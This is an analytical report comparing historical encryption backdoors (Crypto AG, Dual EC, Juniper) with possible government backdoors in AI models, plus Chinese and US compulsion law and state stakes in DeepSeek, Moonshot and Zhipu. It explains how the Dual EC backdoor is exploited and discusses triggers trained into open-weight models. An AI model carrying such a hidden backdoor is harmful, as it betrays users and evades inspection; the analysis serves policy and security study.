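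The CIA ran Crypto AG until 2018, according to current and former officials, and subsidised it after it stopped making money in the 1990s. Many governments never got round to replacing their old machines. By the time the operation became public in 2020, the CIA had sold the company's assets and had little left to lose from exposure. The Swiss government suspended the successor companies' general export licences. Andreas Linde, who had bought the international business, said that acquiring the Crypto name was "probably one of the most stupid decisions I've ever made".

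Specialists had suspected the rigging for decades. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the story "not new news" in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier on Security, 2020), and the Baltimore Sun had reported on the NSA's relationship with the company in 1995. But without documents, these suspicions hadn't been enough to close the company.

### What the Swiss inquiry established

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service let the exports continue and gathered technical details and customer lists so that it could break the codes too. It later obtained this information reliably, with the consent of the American agencies. GPDel concluded that Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what the company did.

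When the Swiss police investigated the company in the 1990s, the intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the company. Successive defence ministers were also not informed, until the service's director told Viola Amherd in August 2019. According to the CIA history, a company director had told one of her predecessors in the 1990s. The former minister did not remember learning about the operation, and GPDel couldn't establish whether the conversation had taken place.

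Swiss law did little to restrain the operation once the Swiss service was involved. GPDel found that Swiss and foreign agencies could lawfully jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. It objected that such a politically important decision should have gone to ministers.

Tampering is hard to prove, as an earlier investigation showed. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the police that German and American intelligence owned the company and were ordering it to build in weaknesses. Army signals experts couldn't get a suitable machine until 1982, when they obtained one from a neighbouring country. They found that its circuits didn't match its documentation, but concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

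GPDel believes the machines Crypto AG sold to the Swiss government were always secure, partly because Swiss experts could check them and influence their design. It recommends using domestic suppliers that can show they are Swiss-owned. But Crypto AG had passed for a Swiss company, and another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to the federal government. A buyer therefore needs people who can test the product as well as a supplier with a trusted owner.

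### A backdoor in a public standard

In the second case, the NSA influenced products that it didn't own. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a method for producing numbers that look random. Computers use such numbers to make the secret keys that protect emails, bank transfers and other private data. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual EC as one of four approved random number generators in June 2006. Programmers rely on NIST's standards because few can judge cryptography themselves. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace how the NSA supplied the generator while NIST listed only its own employees as authors. American delegates also persuaded the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt it. Nineteen of the 24 voting countries had already approved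 an ISO draft without Dual EC, but the American delegation objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement.

Dual EC relies on an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by 7 means adding seven copies of it. Computers can multiply a point by an enormous number quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work out that number from the starting point and the result. The standard includes two fixed, public points, P and Q.

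The generator works as follows:

1. It starts with a secret number, s, called its *state*.
2. It multiplies Q by s, which gives another point. It releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its "random" output.
3. It multiplies P by s. The horizontal coordinate of this point becomes the next state, and the process repeats.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number, d, for which P = d × Q. That person can predict the generator:

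1. Computers send some random numbers openly when they set up a connection, so the eavesdropper can record one. In a typical case it contains 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing two and so recovers a short list of candidates for the point s × Q.
2. The eavesdropper multiplies each candidate by d. For the right one, d × (s × Q) is the same as s × (d × Q), which is s × P. Its horizontal coordinate is the next state.
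3. The eavesdropper runs the generator forward from each candidate state and keeps the one that matches the output that follows. From then on, the eavesdropper can calculate every number that the generator produces, including secret keys.

The trick is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that d is 3. If the state is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105 without knowing that the state was 7. Anyone could find d here by dividing 15 by 5, but the equivalent division on the elliptic curve is impractical, so the published points look harmless to anyone who doesn't already know d.

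A designer can avoid the problem by choosing Q through a public procedure, so that nobody knows d. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that it was essentially the public half of a key whose private half was random. He added that the NSA had rejected the safer method and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues struggle to think of a legitimate reason for that ban. There is strong public evidence about how the NSA planted this weakness, but much less about whose messages it read as a result.

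### Six years between warning and withdrawal

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference. They pointed out that the standard didn't explain where the point Q came from, that a number linking the two points must exist, and that anyone who knew this number could predict the output, but they couldn't show that anyone knew it. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier on Security), Schneier called the weakness a backdoor and advised programmers to avoid the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept Dual EC in the standard.

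After that, most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC, which was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives and produced output that wasn't properly random. But dozens of commercial software libraries included it. The security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the preferred option. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

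The NSA therefore got its backdoor through a standard and a contract, without buying a company as the CIA had. RSA and the companies that used its toolkit remained independent, so checking who owned them would have revealed nothing about Dual EC.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Cryptography Engineering's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recorded that within two weeks RSA warned developers not to use Dual_EC_DRBG, its own default generator. NIST removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

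Dual_EC_DRBG's poor quality seems to have limited its spread more than law or allies' objections did, since programmers had little reason to choose it unless someone paid them or a standard encouraged them. The NSA had gained the access, but NIST and RSA did most of the visible repair work after the backdoor was discovered. NIST had to withdraw a standard, and RSA had to tell its customers to change their software.

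### Someone changes the lock at Juniper

Anyone who learned how a rigged Crypto AG machine worked could try to break its codes, as Swiss intelligence did. Dual EC seemed to guard against this, because even someone who fully understood the backdoor couldn't use it without the secret value d. This would let the NSA weaken other people's security while keeping rival governments out.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC in 2008 to devices that companies use to connect their offices securely over the internet. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. But *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that a programming error made the devices skip the second generator and send out raw Dual EC output. The same release also increased, from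 20 bytes to 32, the length of a number that the devices sent openly at the start of each connection. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes for the attack to be practical. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from going above 20, but these changes alone don't establish that anyone intended to make spying easier.

In 2012, according to Cryptography Engineering (2015), somebody altered the code again, replacing Juniper's Q with another point, presumably one for which they knew d. Changing a few constants let them decrypt traffic they recorded, without discovering anyone's secret number, writing a new backdoor, or sending the devices anything that might attract attention. Juniper announced the unauthorised code in December 2015 and issued a repair, but didn't disclose who was responsible.

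Checkoway and colleagues tested this by installing their own Q on a real Juniper device. They could then decrypt a single connection without seeing any other traffic. They don't know whether anybody ever held the secret number for Juniper's original Q. If nobody did, the 2012 intruder was the first person able to use a weakness that had been in the product for four years.

The mathematics kept outsiders from finding d, but it did not protect against someone who could edit the code. A government that promotes a backdoor only it can use must therefore rely on every company that installs the backdoor to protect the code for as long as the product is in service. If one company fails to do so, as Juniper did, a rival can read the traffic of the government's own companies.

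### How well the comparison with AI models holds

Governments buy cipher machines to protect secrets, so a rigged machine gives a spy the messages that its owner most wants to hide. Much of what people type into a language model, by contrast, would not interest an intelligence service. Crypto AG's customers also had no access to the designs, whereas anyone can study published weights for as long as they like. With Dual EC, at least three people outside the NSA had noticed the possible backdoor by 2005, before NIST had finished the standard, because they could read the published draft. A government considering a backdoor in an open-weight model would have to worry that one of thousands of curious researchers would find it.

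But the people who found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG were reading a few equations. They could point to one constant with no stated origin and write down how to exploit it. In a large model, no one can explain where any particular weight came from, so an unexplained one isn't suspicious. Researchers can't read weights the way a programmer reads code, and publishing them reveals much less than publishing an algorithm does. Even Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in the standard for years after a correct public warning, because nobody could prove that anyone had the secret number.

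Crypto AG is the closer precedent for hosted AI models, and Dual EC for open ones. Crypto AG could sell a secure machine to Switzerland and a rigged one to Iran, and only the provider of a hosted model can similarly choose who gets which version.

Both cases involve Western governments, but this is weak evidence that Western governments backdoor encryption products more often than others do. The public learned about these cases from leaked documents, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry, which would be less likely to expose a similar Chinese or Russian operation.

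The Juniper case may be the most relevant to open-weight models. The intruder had to get unauthorised code into Juniper's own product, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model, train a trigger into it and publish the result as an improved version. Investigators who found the trigger would need to test the original model before blaming its developer or the developer's government.

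## What the law can compel: Huawei in China and Apple in the United States

The CIA secretly bought Crypto AG, and the NSA reportedly paid RSA. A government can also order a company to help, if its law allows. Western governments have argued for years that China could do this, mostly over Huawei's network equipment. Huawei describes itself as employee-owned, so the case against it has rested more on legal compulsion than on ownership. DeepSeek and Alibaba are subject to the same Chinese laws.

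### The duty to help Chinese intelligence

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep what they know about it secret. The law doesn't define "organisations". In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, Carlsson (2025) notes that an earlier draft listed companies, political parties and other bodies. Carlsson thinks legislators dropped the list so that nobody could claim to be exempt.

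Defenders of Chinese companies often cite Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. But the law does not make any judge responsible for checking whether an agency has complied.

Article 14 lets the agencies call on particular organisations and people for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation". English translations often render the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, as "request", but it can also mean "require". Under a later article, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. None of these articles mentions backdoors, so the text neither clearly authorises a demand for one nor rules it out.

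Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw a shift "from defense to offense", because China's earlier Counterespionage Law had mostly required people to help catch foreign spies, while the new law required them to help China's own spies. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* emphasizes continuity more, because Chinese agencies had long made citizens cooperate without such a law. If that is right, repealing Article 7 of the new law would change little.

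Other laws add narrower duties. Article 41 of the Counterespionage Law requires internet and telecoms companies to assist espionage investigations (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and state-security agencies. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when these agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. They also need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force.

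NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the American counterintelligence centre, warns that these laws also give Beijing wider grounds to obtain data that American firms hold in China and may force the firms' Chinese employees to assist Chinese intelligence services.

A rule on software flaws may help spies more than any of these duties. Since September 2021, companies that supply network hardware and software in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The rule also restricts what anyone may publish about a flaw before a fix is ready. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that some of these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

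An agency that learns of a flaw early can exploit it before customers install the patch. This gives it much of the benefit of a backdoor without asking anyone to plant one, and the engineers have only filed a security report. For an AI developer, the rule would probably cover flaws in the software that runs a hosted model, but it is less clear whether it would cover a weakness in the weights.

### Could Huawei refuse?

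In May 2018 Huawei sent the American telecoms regulator a 37-page legal opinion it had commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Zhong Lun concluded that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to make Huawei plant a backdoor, and that the National Intelligence Law doesn't apply to the company's subsidiaries and employees abroad. In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) put these claims to other lawyers.

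Huawei's publicity material in Poland presented the advice as independent. The London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed it and called it sound, but said the firm wasn't authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* also points out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. That Party role is a reason to read the opinion carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

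None of the statutes mentions a duty to build backdoors, which gives Huawei's argument some support. Lester Ross, a partner at the American law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, nonetheless called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how far the duty to cooperate extends. The lawyers were more confident that Huawei would have to hand over data. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, told Yang that Huawei could not refuse to cooperate with national security investigations, and others agreed that it would struggle to withhold data stored in China. Similarly, the legal basis for demanding a chatbot's logs from an AI developer is much firmer than the basis for demanding that its engineers train a backdoor into the next model.

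Zhong Lun also argued that Chinese law protects a company's "legitimate interests". Yang found no public example of a company that had used this protection to refuse a demand and stayed in China. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so the lack of a published precedent is normal. But The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes a counterespionage provision that treats refusing to give legally required help as intentional obstruction, so a company that tested its rights would take a considerable risk.

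Zhong Lun's claim about foreign subsidiaries is also disputed. Carlsson thinks the law can cover them, because a company's nationality generally follows that of its parent. The parent could tell a subsidiary in Stockholm to cooperate, or replace its managers with Chinese citizens, who have a duty to help wherever they live. The law covers a foreign company's Chinese branch but not its parent. A Chinese deputy foreign minister said in 2019 that the government asks Chinese companies to obey local law abroad. This is a political assurance, which the government could withdraw without changing the law.

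Specialists in Chinese law disagree. In a post quoted in *Huawei*, a page on a critic's website, Donald Clarke of George Washington University says he published an analysis and found Zhong Lun's case unconvincing. He also says that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

Their disagreement matters less if the Communist Party can override the statutes. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that the question of territory was "a red herring", since a company that refuses the state will face consequences "be they legal or more sinister". USCC's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, similarly concludes that the Party uses law "to wield power, not constrain it". The commission's job is to look for threats from China, but Carlsson, writing for a Swedish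 research centre, largely agrees, and attributes the difficulty of refusing to basic power relations and custom rather than to any law. On this view, Huawei could be right about Article 7 and still be unable to refuse the state.

### What British engineers found in Huawei's code

Britain tried to settle the matter by examining Huawei's equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened and paid for an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire, run by British staff with security clearance. They inspected Huawei's source code and reported to an oversight board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

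The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Some of these versions were old and had publicly known flaws, and a company fixing so many copies can easily miss one. The engineers also couldn't reliably rebuild Huawei's programs from the source code they were given, so they couldn't be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

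The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe these defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. This is one of the best-informed public judgements on a Chinese supplier, since few other governments had such access. But it concerned the defects the engineers had found, and the board said it could give only limited assurance about the rest. Bad engineering also helps spies, whoever is responsible for it, because it leaves more flaws to exploit and makes deliberate flaws harder to spot.

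American officials offered little public evidence against Huawei. In 2019 an NSA official said that nobody should expect a "smoking gun", according to CyberScoop's *No 'smoking gun' evidence coming on Huawei, NSA official says*. Security experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US likely exaggerated Huawei threat, security experts say* said that Chinese hackers didn't need secret access to Huawei's routers because networks were already badly protected. The US criminal case against the company contains no allegation of espionage, as an opinion piece in Fierce Network, *The gaping hole in America's case against Huawei*, points out.

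In July 2020 Britain ordered its telecom operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to use different chips, and British engineers doubted that they could vouch for equipment made with them.

### Apple and the order to write new software

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone issued by the county government, but it was locked with a passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

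On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help. Apple was to write a special version of its operating system for this one phone. The new software would:

- disable the automatic erasure;
- remove the delays between guesses;
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand.

Only Apple could do this easily, because an iPhone installs system software only if Apple has digitally signed it. The judge allowed Apple to keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

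The legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The judges considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, whether the burden was reasonable and whether the government needed the company's help.

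Apple refused and asked the judge to withdraw the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software. It also argued that Congress had considered forcing companies to unlock devices and chosen not to, that computer code is a form of speech the government can't compel, and that other prosecutors would soon demand the same software. The government replied that it wanted help with a single phone, that Apple could easily afford it, and that a company shouldn't be able to design products that a search warrant can't reach.

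The court never decided who was right, because the day before the hearing in March the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it said that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge had meanwhile ruled that the All Writs Act didn't give him the power to compel Apple to help. The government appealed, but dropped the case after somebody supplied the passcode. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI hadn't asked all its own technical staff for a solution before it told the court that it needed Apple.

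The US government could therefore still ask a court to make an AI developer alter a hosted model, for example to record what one suspect types. The developer could repeat Apple's arguments, but nobody knows whether they would succeed. Apple was, however, able to fight the order publicly, in court filings anyone could read, and was not punished for refusing.

### Secret demands for foreigners' data

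The American government uses less public powers for most intelligence work. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules for up to a year at a time. It doesn't approve individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Once the court has approved the rules, the government sends companies written directives to hand over the targets' messages.

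Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives failed to extend it, but collection continues. The court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire, so companies must still comply. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that this period ends on 17 March 2027. In mid-November Congress was still considering reviving Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

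If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target they want to monitor through American companies, and probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect foreigners much better than the present system does. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

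In *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defends the programme as aimed at spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. But the legal test is broader than his list because "foreign intelligence" includes information relevant to American foreign policy, so a foreign official preparing for trade talks could qualify as a target.

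Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center lawyer, also told Congress that a 2024 amendment lets the government demand help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". An AI developer that stores customers' conversations would probably be among them, though no directive to an AI developer is public. Directives can demand any "assistance" that the collection requires. The statute doesn't specify whether this could include altering a product, so American law has some of the vagueness that critics object to in Article 7.

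An American company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, which can also fine it for contempt if it disobeys an order. Yahoo brought such a challenge under an earlier version of the law. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost on appeal in 2008. The case was secret, and the public didn't learn for certain that the company was Yahoo until 2013.

In criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control even when they store it in another country. Microsoft had won an appeal against a warrant for emails on its servers in Dublin, and Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could decide the case. Prosecutors generally still need a warrant to read messages, including those of foreign customers. A provider can object that disclosure would break another country's law, but the Act's own procedure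 for this covers only countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States.

The FBI can also obtain some records without asking a judge. It can issue *national security letters* for customers' names, addresses and billing records, but not for the content of their messages. Most come with a *gag order*, which forbids the recipient to reveal the letter. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received one in 2004 and couldn't discuss it fully until a court lifted the last restrictions in 2015. Companies can now make the government justify a gag order in court. They may also publish the number of letters they receive, but only in ranges such as 0 to 499.

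The Defense Production Act covers goods and services rather than surveillance. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed it many times. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of very large AI models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

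The Act could plausibly give the Pentagon priority access to a developer's computing power. It is much less certain that the Act could make a developer build a model without its usual safeguards. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it doesn't supply such a model. The government could answer that it was ordering the same product with different settings.

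### Chinese and American law compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can demand what?** | Intelligence, police and state-security agencies can demand "necessary" help, without a clear limit on its form | The FBI can demand account records; prosecutors can demand stored data; intelligence agencies can demand foreigners' messages; the president can demand priority for defence orders |
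| **Can a firm refuse in court?** | Nobody has found a public case | Yes, though sometimes only in a secret court |
| **May it tell anyone?** | It must keep intelligence work secret | Often not, but it can challenge a gag and publish approximate totals |
| **What protects foreigners?** | A general promise to respect lawful rights | Usually a warrant in criminal cases, but no individual court order under Section 702 |

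The largest difference is in the second row. China lets companies sue government agencies over many decisions, but its courts can't hear cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. Defenders of Article 7 can cite the right to report officials who abuse their powers, but those reports go to other officials. American companies have repeatedly sued their government and sometimes won, as Microsoft did. Anthropic sued the Pentagon more recently.

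This helps a foreign customer only if the company chooses to fight the demand, because the customer usually doesn't know about it and so can't object. The company also has little reason to spend money on a case that it will probably lose and that, being secret, can't improve its reputation.

China and the United States are more alike on secrecy. In both, a company may have to hide a government demand from the people it affects. Unlike Chinese law, American law provides ways to lift the secrecy, though they are slow.

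### How Europeans see the two systems

European courts and regulators have found fault with both systems. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States. The case began with a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The judges held that American surveillance, including under Section 702, went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

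President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that required the agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate. It also created a review court for complaints from approved countries, which include the EU's members. People who complain are never told whether the United States was spying on them, only that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The European Commission accepted this arrangement in 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025. But the arrangement depends on the order, which a president can revoke, and most countries aren't on the approved list.

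The reform that American campaigners want most would require agencies to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that agencies could still search for foreigners' messages without one, so the reform would not help foreigners. They could gain more from another part of a Senate bill, described by the Congressional Research Service, that would narrow the range of companies the government can compel to help.

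China has never had a comparable agreement with the EU. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had let staff in China view European users' data without showing that the data would be as well protected there as in the EU. TikTok had acknowledged in its own assessment that several Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, differed materially from European standards. It said it would appeal. A month later Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful because the company hadn't shown that German users' data was safe from the Chinese authorities.

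Neither regulator had to prove that Chinese intelligence had read anybody's data. Under European law, a regulator considers whether a foreign state may demand the data and whether the user would have a remedy, and it can answer both questions from the statutes. Secrecy rules in China and the United States make it hard to find out whether either government has ever actually made such a demand of an AI developer.

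## Who owns the developers: DeepSeek's state shareholder and Washington's proposed stake in OpenAI

China's intelligence law applies to DeepSeek whoever owns the company. Until 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned most of it and had funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In June 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time, including a Chinese state fund. That month President Trump said the US government might take stakes in American AI developers.

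A shareholding may add little to a government's power over a developer where the law already lets the government compel the company, though critics of both moves worry that part-ownership will lead to control. Owning shares might even encourage restraint, because a shareholder loses money if the product gets a bad reputation.

### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek changed its mind about outside money because it needed computing power and wanted to improve staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of this himself, as Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*.

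The other large investors included the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* describes the unusual terms they accepted. They put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang, who decides how the partnership votes its DeepSeek shares, and they can't sell for five years. Only a state-backed AI fund reportedly bought its shares directly and kept its votes.

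Reports disagreed about which state fund this was. Before the round closed, some speculated that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a semiconductor fund usually called the Big Fund, would lead it. In July, DeepSeek's updated company registration listed a different fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, as a shareholder with about 0.28%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The two are easy to confuse. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in The Wire China that the AI fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund.

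The AI fund paid about 1 billion yuan, which would buy 0.25% of the company at the 400 billion valuation that Jiang and Chen give. The registered figure is slightly higher, probably because the valuation was lower. A Chinese luggage maker told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion. 郭 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the AI fund's payment at about 980 million yuan, which would buy 0.28% at that valuation.

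Liang held 81.6% in August, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese share registers, so the AI fund can't win or block a vote. But under Chinese company law, any shareholder in a private limited company may read its board resolutions, financial reports and shareholder meeting minutes. Tencent invested about ten times as much as the AI fund, but through the partnership, so it doesn't automatically have this right and may know less about DeepSeek than the fund does.

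### More state money, few extra votes

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to figures from The Information, an American technology publication, cited in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). These investors included the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment bank Citic Securities.

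These investors joined a second partnership, also without votes. A company 99% owned by Liang manages it. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from this structure. DeepSeek also rejected some would-be investors, and those who asked for better terms were told the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek was therefore able to set at least the terms of the investment, even for state-owned companies.

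The AI fund invested another billion yuan, probably by buying shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by 3.471 million yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), but the new partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for only 3.439 million. The difference is 0.16% of the company, which is what a billion yuan would have bought at the new valuation. If the AI fund bought those shares, it now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek.

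Counting the partnership too, state-owned investors have a financial interest of nearly 5%:

- Their share of the second round was 27% of 105.5 billion yuan, or about 28.5 billion. At the new valuation, that is 4.6% of DeepSeek.
- The AI fund's June stake has shrunk to about 0.23%, because DeepSeek has issued new shares since then.

IT之家 puts Liang's remaining interest at about 67.4%, and he also controls both partnerships' votes. DeepSeek hasn't announced the terms itself, but it may soon have to publish more about them. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that the company plans to file for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026, and a prospectus would normally disclose any special rights that shareholders hold.

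### What a 1% golden share can do

The Chinese state has gained much more influence over other companies through stakes almost as small. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study by Sayari, which sells ownership data, traces several of these stakes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2017 the CAC ordered online news services to adopt a "special management" system, and funds linked to the CAC then began buying golden shares in internet companies.

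In April 2021 one of these funds bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The subsidiary then appointed Wu Shugang, who had long worked for the CAC, as a director. Under the company's charter, Wu has a say in its strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution. He also votes on who holds the top three executive jobs and how much they earn.

In January 2023 another CAC fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Sayari says the regulator used the stake to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The subsidiary gained a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official, who may be the same person. Golden shares don't all carry the same rights. The video company Kuaishou said that a Beijing state broadcaster that bought 1% of it had no veto over its business.

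Wu has only one vote as a director, but ByteDance's executives have good reason to listen to him even when they could outvote him, because they know his former employer regulates their apps. It is hard to tell how much of his influence comes from the share and how much from the regulator's other powers.

DeepSeek's state shareholder looks weaker than this. Nobody has reported that it has a board seat or a veto, and it is an industrial fund rather than a censor. Zhang thinks the government invested to coordinate DeepSeek's work with China's chip industry. DeepSeek adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and users who run them on Chinese hardware add to demand for it. Supporting the chip industry would be a state end, but it has little to do with spying or sabotage.

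The lack of reports of special rights is only weak evidence that none exist. Sayari notes that Chinese company records don't identify golden shares, so investigators have to look for clues, such as a 1% stake or the sudden appointment of a director with no previous connection to the company.

### State money in Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of which is a government body. WireScreen traced the investors behind each shareholder and found eighteen government bodies with a combined interest of 18.1% in Moonshot's Chinese operating company. The largest is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, and most of the others are provincial, city and district offices.

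These are *look-through* percentages, which WireScreen calculates by multiplying the stakes at each level. For example, if a city supplied half the money in a fund that owned 10% of Moonshot, the city's interest would be 5%. That would be its share of the profits, but the fund's manager would normally cast the votes. The Communist Party could in principle tell all eighteen bodies what to ask for, but the bodies would still need to persuade the fund managers, and Moonshot's founder holds 51.8%.

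At Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, government bodies own 4.9% and Tsinghua University, a state university, owns another 3.5%. Eight other shareholders, who have agreed to act together, control 30.2%. Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong, so it had to disclose these figures in its prospectus.

Zhipu is also the developer whose reported ties to the Chinese military have attracted the most attention in Washington. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report with an annex on Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story on the report, people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. What they discussed is not public.

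The report also cites procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. These records are good evidence that the military wants to use the models but poor evidence about the developers, because any army can download open weights without asking them. The visits to Zhipu suggest direct contact, but the officers might have come as ordinary customers, and no public evidence shows that they asked Zhipu to change a model.

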